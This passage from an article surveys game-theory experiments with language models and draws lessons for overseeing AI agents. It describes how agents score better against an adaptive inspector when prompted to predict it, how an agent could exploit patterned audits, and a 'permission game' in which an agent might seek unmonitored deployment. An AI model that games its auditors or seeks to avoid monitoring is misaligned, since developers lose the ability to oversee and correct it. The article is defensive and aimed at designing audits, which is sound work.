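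GPT-5 Nano's play fits backward induction, but a model that considered only the current round would also defect every time. A better test of foresight would need a game in which looking ahead changes which move seems best. In the permission game, for example, an agent with no foresight might make a request because unmonitored deployment is the outcome it most prefers.

Affonso also found large changes between model generations. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size may explain part of OpenAI's drop, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so these figures shouldn't serve as estimates for current agents.

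### Playing against an inspector

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game that closely resembles the audit game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The language model was always the employee, and it played 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices. The game tests whether a player can predict an opponent and respond well, but it doesn't test backward induction because the moves within a round are simultaneous.

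In a second condition, the model first predicted the inspector's choice, and its move was then the best response to that prediction. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5, which reasons without a special prompt, did about as well as the 67 human participants, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The other combinations did worse than people. All four models now have successors.

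Better prediction cannot explain all of these gains. GPT-4.1 predicted the inspector better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, yet both earned far more with the new prompt. Perhaps they became harder for the inspector to predict, since groups that changed their move more often tended to earn more.

Other kinds of prompting have less consistent effects. *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 13 games, including some where one player moves first and the other responds. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models but sometimes led stronger ones to worse choices. The best performers, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now out of date.

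For a developer, the size of the prompting effect matters more than the ranking of old models. An agent that looks easy to audit under one prompt may do much better against the auditor under another. The risk is greatest if the auditor reacts to the agent's recent behaviour, because the agent can exploit the pattern in those reactions. Independent random audits at a fixed rate avoid creating such a pattern.

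### What carries over to oversight

The centipede results are a poor guide to how often backward induction would fail in oversight, because games differ in how much doubt about the other player would justify departing from the prediction. In Levitt and colleagues' game, a player should depart if it thinks the probability that the opponent will pass is above 1/7. In the permission game, the corresponding threshold for a request is 3/4, so the prediction of routine review holds under much greater doubt about the developer. A developer can calculate such thresholds for its own process before deciding how far to rely on the backward-induction solution.

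The developer's uncertainty about how the agent ranks outcomes is a bigger problem. In every experiment here, the players knew the payoffs, and some language models still didn't choose the higher stated payoff in the last round. In deployment, an agent usually has no table of payoffs, so the developer must infer its ranking from its behaviour. Instructions about helpfulness or caution can change that behaviour, as the generosity instructions did in the centipede game.

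The agent may not treat the interaction as a game. Training on a shared reward, as in Overman and Bayati's tool-use experiment, can produce good coordination without strategic deduction. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will act strategically in a long coding task just because it does so in a textbook game, or that an agent is harmless just because it plays the textbook game badly.

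The experiments do suggest that the developer could test the agent's last decision first, like the one in round 10 of the repeated game. In the permission game, the developer would run simulated trials and tell the agent that any full deployment will be monitored. If the agent still applies, the assumed ranking is wrong or the agent doesn't act on it, and there is little point in testing its foresight yet. If it withdraws, the developer can leave out the announcement to see whether the agent expects monitoring without being told. The developer can use the agent's first move to judge whether it looks ahead only after these tests.

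Such tests should use the same instructions, tools and reasoning settings as the real deployment, and the developer should repeat them for every new version. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were less than six months apart, but a developer that had tested only the first would have badly mispredicted the second's behavior.
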